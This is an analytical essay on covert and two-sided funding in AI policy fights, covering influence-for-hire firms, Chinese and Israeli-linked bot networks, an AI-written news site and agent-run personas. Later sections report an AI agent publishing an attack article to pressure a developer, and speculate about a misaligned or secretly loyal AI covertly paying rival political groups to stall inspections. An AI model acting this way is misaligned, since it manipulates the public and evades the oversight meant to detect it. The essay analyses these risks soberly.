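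Urban Legend's campaigns sometimes conflicted with one another. One common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke", although Build American AI, which one of the posts named, has ties to OpenAI's president. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious line on AI. Most likely, Urban Legend had several clients and didn't mind what they wanted, as an advertising agency might not. If so, it served rival interests as Abramoff and Scanlon did, though nothing suggests that it deceived its clients as they did. If one client paid for both the industry's line and the cautious articles, that would be two-sided funding, but only Urban Legend's client records, not the links, could show whether this happened.

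### Claims about the safety movement's money

The industry's defenders say that their opponents do the same things more politely. Sacks alleged a $1 billion plot that he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Rich donors do pay for a good deal of AI safety advocacy, but it doesn't follow that they created the public's distrust of AI, which has more ordinary explanations. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group critical of the industry, told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and the prospect of losing their jobs to AI.

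Some suspicions have even less evidence behind them. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, his message drew more than 100 million views in a day, and conspiracy theories soon followed. Obsolete replied that no astroturf campaign could achieve this, or the AI industry would have a better image. That argument goes slightly too far, because a sponsor can promote a message at first and real people can then spread it. But popularity isn't evidence of a sponsor, and the people making the accusation are responsible for finding a payment.

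A more substantial complaint concerns groups that call themselves independent while taking money from people close to Anthropic. Public First Action is the clearest example. A Washington Examiner headline about the group's conservative project used the term "AI watchdog", yet the group's largest known donor is an AI company, Anthropic. Anthropic could gain from rules that cost its competitors more than they cost it, or from a reputation as the responsible company. It may also believe the rules are necessary. Officials can weigh these possible motives because Anthropic announced its gifts, but they can't weigh the motives of Public First Action's undisclosed donors.

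The philanthropists Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, so some of the people paying for AI safety advocacy have also had a financial interest in an AI developer. A group that takes their money and praises Anthropic should disclose this. But not every group they support is an ally of the company. Money from both has also gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of the kind of AI that Anthropic builds. Supporting both Anthropic and MIRI looks strange, but it was public, and an investment isn't a payment for advocacy.

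These donors have also funded some of the journalism. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included Coefficient Giving. That is a reason to check its reporting on the industry against other evidence. Its most damaging material about OpenAI consists of text messages from Leamer. In their replies, OpenAI and Leading the Future didn't dispute that the messages exist.

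The safety movement also cultivates influencers. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a bootcamp for creators whose organisers included keltan, a MIRI employee. The organisers tried hard to persuade participants that they didn't have to post about AI. Their advice, as keltan described it, was "No, no, do silly things!" They thought creators who felt free to be themselves would make more authentic videos, and they worried that a programme like theirs could accidentally become an "indoctrination camp".

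The bootcamp differs from offering a creator $5,000 for a video with a set message. Its point of view was clear from its name, and participants knew that the organisers cared about AI safety, but their future audiences may not. A creator who attends, posts comedy for six months and then posts a heartfelt video about extinction has no advertisement to label, and may have come to that opinion honestly. A viewer might still want to know about the bootcamp, just as a viewer of a video about China would want to know if its maker had spent a week as the guest of Build American AI. A line on the creator's profile naming the programme and its funders would give both audiences this information without anyone having to decide which opinions were sincere.

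## Foreign states and hired networks in AI policy disputes

Chinese operators have posed as Americans to argue about tariffs and data centres, and more than 400 apparent sockpuppets (accounts run under false identities) have defended the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China. The tariff operation argued both sides, while the other campaigns each took one. There is still no proven case of a foreign state funding both sides of a dispute over AI policy.

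### What China could gain from each side

China is the obvious state to consider because it is the main target of American chip controls and the main rival of American AI companies. Its AI developers want looser controls so they can buy better chips, but its chipmakers might prefer tight controls, which push Chinese customers to buy from them. A government that cares about both industries could plausibly want either policy, or change its mind as Chinese chips improve.

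A rival of the US gains when an American data centre is cancelled. It gains almost as much when the project is two years late, because the developer has to pay for land and loans while it can't run anything. A state would have a reason to support construction if it had invested in the project or its companies were selling the electrical transformers.

China would gain from a pause in AI development that stopped only American companies. It might oppose a pause that came with a treaty and inspections of Chinese data centres, unless its leaders were worried enough about losing control of AI to want such a pause too. A Chinese agency could therefore secretly support American campaigners for a pause while trying to keep a treaty out of their demands.

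A state that wants stalemate usually needs to back only one side. If Nvidia is already allowed to sell a chip to China, the sales can continue while Congress is deadlocked, so a state that wants the chips only has to help the opponents of new controls. Likewise, opponents of a data centre get most of what they want when the project is stuck in hearings.

Federal limits on AI are the most likely exception. A strict law would slow American companies, but it would also give Washington a basis for asking other countries to accept the same limits. Under a permissive law, those companies would know exactly what they may build. A rival government might prefer years of argument to either law, which would give it a reason to help whichever side was losing. But American companies and donors already spend so much on this fight that a foreign government would have to spend a lot to make a difference.

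### For and against tariffs

The state-linked operation closest to two-sided funding was about trade. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts of Chinese origin that the company banned after a lead from Meta. The operators used ChatGPT to write comments for sites such as X and Bluesky, some supporting American tariffs and some attacking them. They also made logos for invented people, including military veterans who disliked the Trump administration, and asked for code to collect profiles and follower lists.

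The operators often produced opposing posts in the same working session, which is good evidence that one team was behind both. OpenAI concluded that they were probably trying to exploit existing divisions. China presumably wants lower American tariffs, so posts in favour of tariffs are hard to explain as ordinary lobbying. Those posts may have been meant to build an audience, as the Internet Research Agency's devotional posts were. The operators' questions about the best times to post fit that explanation. OpenAI traced the operation to China but did not establish who paid for it.

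Uncle Spam didn't work, whatever its aim. Most of its posts on X got few or no likes or reposts. Some of its accounts had thousands of followers, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether those followers were real people. Its comments gave neither side much it could use, whereas the Russian pages in Houston had at least produced a rally for each side.

### Electricity bills and cartoons of Trump

A year later, OpenAI caught two Chinese operations that dealt with technology policy more directly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, though one of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess. They drew on a real regional newspaper's reporting about what a power grid operator pays for generating capacity, and posted links to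 genuine news stories alongside the comments.

OpenAI thinks the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. The operators also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports. One report recommended lifelike Facebook personas, backup accounts and paid advertising.

The second operation, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American tariffs and accused the US of trying to dominate technology. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One of them called his accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform. Other accounts in what was probably the same network falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

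| Operation | Position | Reported engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Uncle Spam, 2025 | For and against US tariffs | Several platforms, with few or no likes on most posts |
| Data Center Bandwagon, 2026 | Against US data centres | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity |
| Tech and Tariffs, 2026 | Against US tariffs and technological dominance | One platform, with little or no engagement on most posts |

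The two 2026 operations suited a government that competes with American AI companies, and OpenAI describes no posts from either in favour of data centres or tariffs. The operations resemble a 2022 campaign in which a pro-China network of fake accounts attacked the mining company Lynas over a rare earths plant it planned to build in Texas.

OpenAI is not a neutral investigator here, because it needs data centres and gains if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for the company, told CyberScoop that the debate over data centres already existed and that he had seen no sign that the Chinese operation succeeded in interfering in it. That admission is more believable because it goes against OpenAI's interest. Nimmo added that many people on both sides sincerely hold their views.

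### Is foreign money behind the opposition to data centres?

In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience that the opposition to AI projects was not entirely local and that "some of this is foreign-sourced dark money". Gavin Baker, a fund manager, said on the technology podcast *All-In* that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found that wealthy investors were naming particular opponents of their projects but could not connect them to China.

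Investors have a reason to like the theory that China is paying a project's neighbours to object. It lets a developer ask the government to investigate instead of offering the neighbours something in return for the noise and the electricity bills.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main reports behind the claim and found three kinds of evidence. The first is ineffective bot farms like the one OpenAI caught. Masley thinks their behaviour makes it unlikely that the Chinese Communist Party directed them. OpenAI is less dismissive and regards the Bandwagon operators as part of a commercial industry that supports the Party's priorities. Both could be right if a contractor with a quota of posts chose the subject itself.

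The second kind of evidence is critical coverage of data centres in Chinese state media. This shows what the Chinese government would like people to think, but people in American towns can dislike a data centre without being paid by Beijing.

The third is more serious because it involves real money and organisations. A billionaire sympathetic to the Party funds a network of fringe left-wing groups in the US, some of which have started to focus more on data centres. Masley acknowledges that they have helped to block projects in one or two places. To show that China paid for this, an investigator would need evidence that the billionaire was passing on the state's money or following its instructions. Even then, Chinese backing would explain only a couple of local victories.

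Public opinion has moved too far for these groups to be a likely cause. Masley cites two polls of registered voters by Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate. In August 2025, voters were equally split on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 71% opposed it and 21% supported it, so opposition had risen by at least 21 percentage points in nine months. Bandwagon posted its comics during that period, but almost nobody saw them.

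Other polls find much less opposition. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites a Harvard/MIT poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. The two pollsters may have worded the question differently or offered different answer options. Even 32% of Americans is far more people than a few fringe groups could have recruited.

A local group's own history would be better evidence than a national poll. If residents were already filling council meetings before any outside donor appeared, the donor probably didn't create the opposition, though the money may have paid for a lawyer who made it more effective. If China did turn out to be paying some of these groups, it would be funding only one side unless it was also secretly backing a campaign for data centres, which neither Burgum nor Baker alleged.

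### The accounts that defended Nvidia

The largest covert network that investigators have found in the chip dispute took the industry's side. After a press report about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early November 2026, dozens of social media accounts defended him over the next few days. Six of them said, in nearly the same words, that Huang had made clear in May that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips were not going to China.

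The spying allegation remains unproven. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. President Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, traced the accounts to a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets that had been posting about Nvidia on X, Bluesky and Reddit since November 2025. X listed about 80% of them as based in the United States, but it warned on nearly all of those accounts that the location might be wrong. The sockpuppets claimed to be ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and an artist who drew pencil sketches.

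The accounts posted mainly about export controls. They also played down chip smuggling, dismissed calls to slow AI development and attacked Anthropic, whose chief executive disagrees with Nvidia about chips and safety. They most often targeted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter controls. Dozens of the accounts replied to him more than 100 times in total. Others insulted members of Congress from both parties. One account told Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove three times in eight minutes that a post of hers was "simply a lie".

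The effort was fairly small for a network of this size. Johnston counted thousands of posts but gave no exact figure. If the total was 8,000, each account averaged 20 posts about Nvidia in a year. The network replied to McGuire roughly twice a week, which is annoying but not enough to drown anyone out.

The accounts also backed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war that the US has accused of genocide. A sincere community of American day traders and nurse's aides would be unlikely to care about both that group and Nvidia's export licences, so the accounts most likely belonged to a firm with several clients.

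Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Mark (2026), writing on the Investment Watch Blog, reports that the Washington Post also identified roughly 400 accounts and that an Israeli newspaper had previously linked some of them to a company called Koios. Mark's post is a weak source, but it agrees with Johnston about the country and the size of the network.

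BGNES's *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee* summarises what the Israeli newspaper Haaretz learned about Koios from leaked documents from 2022. Koios presents itself as a fraud-prevention firm and was co-founded by a retired Israeli brigadier general. Haaretz linked it to fake accounts that praised Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vucic, and to a campaign for Qatar. Perception, a company run by two advisers to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wrote the messages, and Koios managed the accounts. One of the advisers, Jonatan Urich, denied the report about Qatar, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu aides led PR campaign to boost Qatar’s image*.

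Haaretz's documents describe about 20 fake personas, far fewer than 400. Koios may have grown, or someone else may have bought or inherited some of its accounts. If it really has closed, its former staff could be using the accounts under another name.

Nobody has established who paid for the posts about Nvidia. The company told the Midas Project that it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried to identify their source without success. Nvidia stood to gain from the campaign, but so did its shareholders, the dealers who resell its chips, Chinese companies that want to buy them, and any Chinese officials who want those companies to have them. Knowing who benefited therefore does little to identify the client. The network's Israeli origin doesn't narrow the list much either, because firms like Koios work for foreign clients.

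Everything Johnston found in this dispute supported Nvidia's position. If the same accounts had also demanded tighter controls, investigators would have had to ask whether one client wanted to stir up conflict or two clients had hired the same firm.

### When both sides hire the same firm

Influence-for-hire firms sell covert persuasion to whoever pays. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes one, calling itself Team Jorge, that told undercover reporters it had worked on dozens of presidential elections, though it was pitching its services and may have inflated the number. In 2024, OpenAI banned accounts run by STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) describes STOIC's output as a mix of material against Hamas, Qatar and India's ruling party and in favour of Israel and an Israeli trade union federation. STOIC's attacks on Qatar came about two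 years after another Israeli firm had reportedly worked to improve the country's image.

Qatar's supporters and critics used different firms, as far as anyone knows, but nothing would have stopped them from using the same one. Clients of these firms want secrecy, so they can hardly ask for a public client list. They usually see a report with links and totals, and cannot check what else the firm's accounts are doing. Subcontracting makes a conflict even harder to detect. If Perception devises a campaign and Koios runs the accounts, another consultancy could hire Koios for the opposing campaign without either consultancy knowing. If two rival consultancies each pick at random from three firms that run accounts, there is a one-in-three chance that they pick the same one.

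A firm in this position could earn more by serving one of its clients badly. In the earlier contest, one side has 100 at stake and the other has 25. They spend 16 and 4, so a firm that works for both earns 20. If the firm secretly does only a quarter as much work for each dollar from the stronger client, that client loses its lead and raises its spending to 25. The weaker client, which now has an even chance of winning, raises its spending to 6.25. The firm then earns 31.25, or 56% more, and does 12.5 units of work instead of 20.

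This works only if the stronger client blames its opponent for the poor results and doesn't switch to another firm. Clients of covert campaigns are unusually likely to make that mistake, because they can't ask outsiders to evaluate the work. Abramoff and Scanlon relied on much the same ignorance in their clients.

In AI policy, Urban Legend comes closest to being a vendor shared by both sides. Its influencers mostly promoted the AI industry's position and occasionally a more cautious one, though it is unclear whether it had clients on both sides. Model Republic found Urban Legend's tracking links in more than 8,000 posts, most of them about other subjects.

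Opposing posts from one firm don't prove that it had a client. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, had run roughly 1,000 AI-operated accounts that posted both for and against Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. One of IntelEye's founders said the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse AI models and doesn't run influence campaigns, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but a test is a reasonable explanation for accounts that take both sides.

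Investigators who trace fake accounts therefore risk two opposite mistakes. They may find one network arguing both sides and wrongly conclude that one client wanted a fight. Or they may miss a client that is paying both sides, because it hired a different firm for each and the two networks share no accounts, links or staff.

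## AI agents as campaigners and as paymasters

A client who wants to argue both sides of a dispute may no longer need a firm like Koios, because AI can write the posts and, increasingly, run the accounts. In the simplest case, a person asks a chatbot for text and publishes it. An AI agent, meaning software that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, can run the accounts of several invented people with much less supervision. An agent with access to money could in theory also pay for political activity that nobody told it to support.

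People have used AI to write for both sides. The Chinese operators of Uncle Spam had ChatGPT write posts for and against tariffs in the same sessions. Most of the evidence for agents running opposing personas comes from experiments, and nobody has documented an agent spending money on politics without instructions.

### A reporter called Michael Chen

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee but offered only a written interview. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that in February he had also emailed a group that wants to pause the development of the most powerful AI, asking about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

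Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who could find no sign that Chen existed. Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months without naming an editor or staff writer. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classified 69% of the articles as entirely AI-written and 28% as partly AI-written.

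Detectors make mistakes, but the site's own code also suggested that AI helped produce the articles. It included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and mentioned an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". Acutus had also left its story database open to anyone with a browser. The database showed that an AI reviewer checked each article. Someone then dealt with the reviewer's objections, typically in 44 seconds, and published the article about 10 seconds later. On 42 of the articles, the reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

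A person apparently still chose the topics, typed in background for the AI and clicked the button to publish, so the AI was mostly a writing tool for the articles. "Michael Chen" was probably closer to an agent, because the code refers to interviews that "the agent" submits. Johnston calls his account of how the site worked a best guess.

At least one real expert believed Acutus was what it claimed to be. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with "a number of independent journalists". Another, more aggressive article named the clients of a video business run by John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, and reported that Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. If software sent the messages, whoever chose the topic never had to put that question to the clients personally, which a human reporter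 might have found uncomfortable.

The evidence linking Acutus to political consultants is weaker than the evidence about its software. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them, and Acutus had quoted him as an expert. Novus lists the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffat, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston concluded that the super PAC appeared to be funding Acutus. But Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun", and a list of clients doesn't show that anyone paid for a particular article.

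Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used Acutus without the network's knowledge. That supports Johnston on one point, that a firm working for the network had used the site, but it doesn't establish who owned Acutus or who ordered the articles about AI's critics. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), OpenAI also distanced itself from the site, which published nothing new after the exposé.

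Acutus took one side on AI, criticising both Democratic and Republican states for regulating it. Only about 15% of its articles were about AI. Others favoured drug makers, the cryptocurrency industry or Republican Senate candidates, and Johnston thought the mixture looked like a public relations firm's client list. The same form would presumably have produced an article in favour of the Tennessee bill if someone had typed in different background information.

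### One computer, many characters

In April 2025, Anthropic described an operation that relied more heavily on an agent. A commercial operator had used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments in the voices of invented people and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic didn't name the clients or report that any were on opposite sides of the same dispute.

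IntelEye's accounts, which posted for and against Netanyahu, are the closest known example of AI-run personas on both sides. The company describes them as research, so they are stronger evidence that the technology works than that a client has paid for it.

Experiments suggest that a single model can argue as opposing characters with little difficulty. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) wrote short descriptions of eight characters, ranging from far left to far right, and gave them to four models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Each character replied to 180 threads from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. In half of the runs it answered the original post, and in the other half it argued with the reply the poster had found most convincing. This produced 11,520 replies.

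The character description explained more of the behaviour than the choice of model did. Characters also stuck more closely to their ideology and wrote more extreme things when they had to answer an argument, so debating a fake activist may not expose it.

An AI model scored the replies, though, with no human judges, and it was a version of one of the four models in the test. A model may score its own writing too highly, or identify a "far right" voice by the same clichés it uses to produce one. Olejnik also didn't measure whether the replies persuaded anybody.

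The style of these characters is also easy to control. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent told to act as an "Explainer" averaged 261 words per contribution, while an "Oracle", told to speak rarely, averaged nine. A reader would have little reason to suspect that one person set up both.

### Fewer people who could talk

Keeping false identities distinct used to take a lot of labour. At the Internet Research Agency, someone playing a Texan in the morning and a Muslim activist in the afternoon had to remember what each had said. An AI can work from a stored description of each character and a record of its earlier posts. This saves especially large amounts of labour in a two-sided campaign, because the operator needs twice as many characters and the two sides must sound different.

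Automation also reduces the number of people who know about the operation. If each of the 80 or so people in the Internet Research Agency's American department had an independent 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would have been about 55%. With three employees, it would have been about 3%. Some employees would also refuse to write certain things, or ask why the company was arguing both sides, and replacing them with software that follows its instructions removes that check.

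However, automation creates written records, so a careless engineer may now be a bigger danger to an operator than a disillusioned writer. Acutus exposed its own production log, and OpenAI could study Uncle Spam because the operators had typed their requests into OpenAI's product.

Olejnik points out that an operator who runs a model on their own computer has no provider watching for misuse, so their campaign would never appear in a report by OpenAI or Anthropic. The cases those companies publish are therefore likely to underrepresent careful operators. Olejnik adds that the characters' consistency may give them away, because real people are less consistent.

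### Swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe where this could lead in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied voices, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. They write that one operator could run thousands of personas. Acutus falls well short of this definition because it had one known persona, and a person seems to have approved each article.

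Two of the dangers they describe resemble motives for two-sided funding. A swarm could tell different communities different stories to keep them apart, a form of divide and rule. It could also create a false appearance of agreement between left and right, which might suit a principal who wanted a particular clause in an AI bill.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and acknowledge that platforms and public scepticism may limit them. They also suggest that AI could overcome the limits on cost and speed that held back the Internet Research Agency's human staff. They may be right that AI could produce more posts. But if the agency had little effect because most people ignore political messages from strangers, people could ignore a much larger number of messages too.

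### What the simulations found

Researchers can't ethically release a swarm of AI agents on a real election, so they build artificial social networks for the agents instead. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations with 50 agents. Ten were operatives told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom already leaned towards the campaign's views. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds, and the researchers ran each version three times.

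Some operatives knew only the goal, while others also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, the operatives proposed tactics every five rounds, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a plan.

| What the operatives had | Share of their re-shares that went to teammates | Share of their comments that went to teammates | Re-shares per operative post by ordinary users |
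|---|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 82% | 48% | 0.75 |
| The goal and a list of teammates | 96% | 63% | 1.02 |
| The goal, the list and a shared plan | 94% | 65% | 1.19 |

Giving the agents a list of their teammates was enough to produce most of the coordination. This complicates assigning responsibility, because an investigator who obtained the agents' instructions might find a goal and some names but no order to boost one another's posts, even though whoever wrote the goal would still have started the campaign.

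The operatives' posts also resembled one another far more than ordinary users' posts did, so software that looks for suspicious similarity might detect such a team. If one principal ran two teams on opposing sides, the same software might detect both but report them as unrelated campaigns. Orlando and colleagues simulated only one team, so their results don't show whether a common principal would leave traces in both teams.

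*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which compared 13 pairs of simulations, each with 10,000 simulated civilians. One simulation in each pair also had 1,000 AI operatives and a manager agent that guided them privately. In one set of runs, the operatives had two largely unrelated aims, to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects. In a separate set, they tried to reduce trust in public institutions.

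On a scale from 0 to 10, the operatives raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 each, and lowered trust in institutions by 0.34. These numbers depend heavily on a formula the researchers chose. When a civilian sees a post, the program multiplies the post's persuasiveness by the civilian's trust in its source, a fixed update rate and several other factors.

Suppose a post scores 0.5 for persuasiveness, the civilian's trust is 0.4, the rate is 0.1, the AI judge's confidence is 0.8 and every other factor is 1. The post moves the civilian by 0.016, so about eight such posts would produce a shift of 0.13. If the researchers had set the rate at 0.2, four would have been enough. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real persuasion.

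A side result of the simulation was that, in the runs about public institutions, opinions ended up more spread out with the operatives (4.71 on the simulation's measure) than without them (3.87), although the operatives pushed in only one direction. A likely reason is that civilians who trusted the operatives moved and the others didn't. If real people behaved the same way, a principal who wanted division could get some of it by funding only one side.

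Neither simulation had one operator supporting both sides of a question. The two aims in *IO Factory* come closest, since a single team of agents pursued them together, much as a vendor might serve two clients. The campaigns were also unrealistically large, with operatives making up one in five accounts in the smaller simulation and one in 11 in the larger. Olejnik led both the study of the eight characters and *IO Factory*, and three people worked on both *IO Factory* and the swarm paper, so these works shouldn't count as independent confirmation of one another.

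### Agents that hold money and hire people

Agents already handle real money, but in all the documented examples they act for a person or company. In August 2025, Matt Hodges asked ChatGPT's agent to give $50 to Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, as he recounts in *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*. The agent found the campaign's website, chose the amount and began the payment. When it reached a form that required personal details, it handed control back to Hodges, who had set up a temporary card for the donation.

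The agent was following Hodges's instructions, so this was an ordinary donation made with an AI's help. Hodges thought a saved login might have let the agent finish without him, but he didn't try it. He also wondered how a user would know that a malicious website hadn't redirected the agent to Brown's opponent, Jon Husted. A donor could then fund the wrong side, or both sides, by accident.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave one called Luna much more freedom. Luna manages a shop in San Francisco with a budget and a corporate card from the company, as Retail Customer Experience reported. According to Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, the agent can use a bank account and hire people. Luna chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs legally employs them, Fortune (2026) reported. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, although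 the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS' *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

Other AI agents have sought to hire people through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and lets agents advertise small jobs. The Decoder found one offer of $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", though it suspected that the whole site was a joke. The Internet Research Agency had paid people for this kind of errand, and an agent could easily do the same with a political sign.

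It's hard to tell how much of this hiring is the agents' own doing. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 jobs on RentAHuman and found that 99 came through channels meant for software. A person can also post through those channels with a simple program, so 99 is an upper limit on how many of these jobs agents chose to post. Some of the jobs involved impersonation or fraud with credentials. JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the hiring agent usually works for a company or a developer.

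The site may also be much less busy than its claim of more than 776,000 sign-ups implies. A reporter who looked for work there for two days earned nothing, as the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) suggests.

The best-known campaign that an AI agent may have run without orders involved no money. In early 2026, a software developer rejected code that an AI agent had submitted to a widely used project. The agent then published an article attacking him, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. Schneier (2026) reposted the developer's summary in *Malicious AI*, which described the agent as autonomous and its owner as unknown. A reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. The same doubt would apply to any political payment by an agent, because an owner who had ordered it could blame the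 software.

### Could an AI be the principal?

A more speculative worry is that an AI might itself want to pay rival camps. Apart from the basic facts about agents and money, this argument is conjecture.

Suppose a misaligned AI, one pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, manages purchasing for a large company and can pay consultants and nonprofits. A law requiring outside inspections might expose that goal, so the AI would have a reason to delay the law. It might then secretly fund groups on both sides until the legislative session ended.

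A payer who wants stalemate can usually get it by funding only the weaker side. Divide and rule is a better reason for the AI to pay both. A movement that wants to halt AI development and one that wants companies to continue under supervision would both accept inspections, and together they might have the votes to require them, so the AI could gain by keeping them at odds.

An AI might instead be secretly loyal to someone who trained or altered it to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. That person would be the principal, and the AI would only be an intermediary. Using an AI would appeal to them because, unlike a human accomplice, it couldn't sell the story to a newspaper.

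A misaligned AI is harder to fit into the usual definition of a principal, because the money would belong to the AI's owner but the payments would serve the AI's goal. Abramoff and Scanlon raised a similar difficulty when they used their clients' money partly for their own ends. Holding them responsible required no new theory, but a court can punish a lobbyist and can't punish an AI.

An agent would also struggle to pay anyone without using a person's identity. Hodges had to supply his own details, and Luna couldn't complete a lease alone. Identity checks would be a much smaller obstacle for an agent that already had permission to use its owner's accounts, because every payment would carry the owner's name.

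The law doesn't recognise an AI as a person who can own money or sign a contract. This makes it hard for an AI to build up its own fund, but the AI may still be able to transfer money. The main effect is that investigators will always have an owner to question. If the owner knows nothing, investigators may trace the money to a bank account and then to a set of instructions that don't mention politics.

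Someone could settle the matter by reading the logs. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 payments a month and 20 of them go to political groups. An auditor who checks a random 1% of the payments has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and checking 10% raises the chance to about 88%. Searching every payment for the names of known campaign groups would take less work and probably find more, unless the money went through an intermediary. Someone at Acutus approved articles so quickly that it suggests people may stop checking long before an agent does anything strange.

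The strongest reason for doubt is that an AI with such a goal would have easier ways to pursue it. It could bias its advice to the officials and lobbyists who already use it, without needing a bank account. Many companies and donors also oppose AI regulation for their own reasons, so the delay might happen without its help. Diverting $100,000 would add less than 0.1% to the $125 million in Leading the Future's filings. And if anyone discovered that an AI had been secretly paying political groups, that would strengthen the case for the inspections it was trying to avoid.

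A secretly loyal AI faces fewer of these problems, because the person behind it could supply the money and the identity. But a rich person with a good lawyer can already give anonymously and legally through a 501(c)(4), so the AI would be worth using only for someone who couldn't risk telling a lawyer about the plan.

A more mundane failure seems more likely than either of these, though this is also a guess. A company might assign one agent to improve its reputation with parents and another to protect it from new rules. The first might sponsor a child-safety group that supports a bill, while the second might pay a trade association that opposes it. Nobody would have planned this, just as Andreessen Horowitz probably didn't plan to back groups on both sides of SB 315.

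## How hidden common funding is traced, and what the law requires

A company whose own software had accidentally funded the campaigns both for and against a bill could find out by searching its accounts. An outsider has to start from the two campaigns, without access to anyone's bank records. They need to establish each campaign's funding provenance, the path its money took from the original source, and then check whether both paths lead back to the same source.

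### Five payments, two public records

Suppose a company gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which gives it to a super PAC. The super PAC hires a consulting firm, the firm hires a marketing agency, and the agency pays an influencer to make a video. All five payments leave records, but the public can normally see only two.

| Payment | Record | Rule that creates it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
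| Company to nonprofit | The nonprofit's list of donors | Federal tax rules | The nonprofit, and anyone who can subpoena it |
| Nonprofit to super PAC | The super PAC's report of donors | Federal Election Campaign Act | Everyone |
| Super PAC to consulting firm | The super PAC's report of spending | Federal Election Campaign Act | Everyone |
| Consulting firm to agency | Contract and invoices | Ordinary business and tax rules | The two firms, and anyone who can subpoena them |
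| Agency to influencer | Contract and invoices | Ordinary business and tax rules | The agency and the influencer, and anyone who can subpoena them |

Public records usually identify the nonprofit but not its donors. Until 2020, a 501(c)(4) had to report the names of its larger donors confidentially to the IRS. The Treasury dropped that requirement, and these groups now only have to keep the names in their own files. A 501(c)(4) that buys ads urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate must still name the donors who gave for that purpose. It can avoid naming them by passing the money to a super PAC or by running ads about a bill that don't mention an election.

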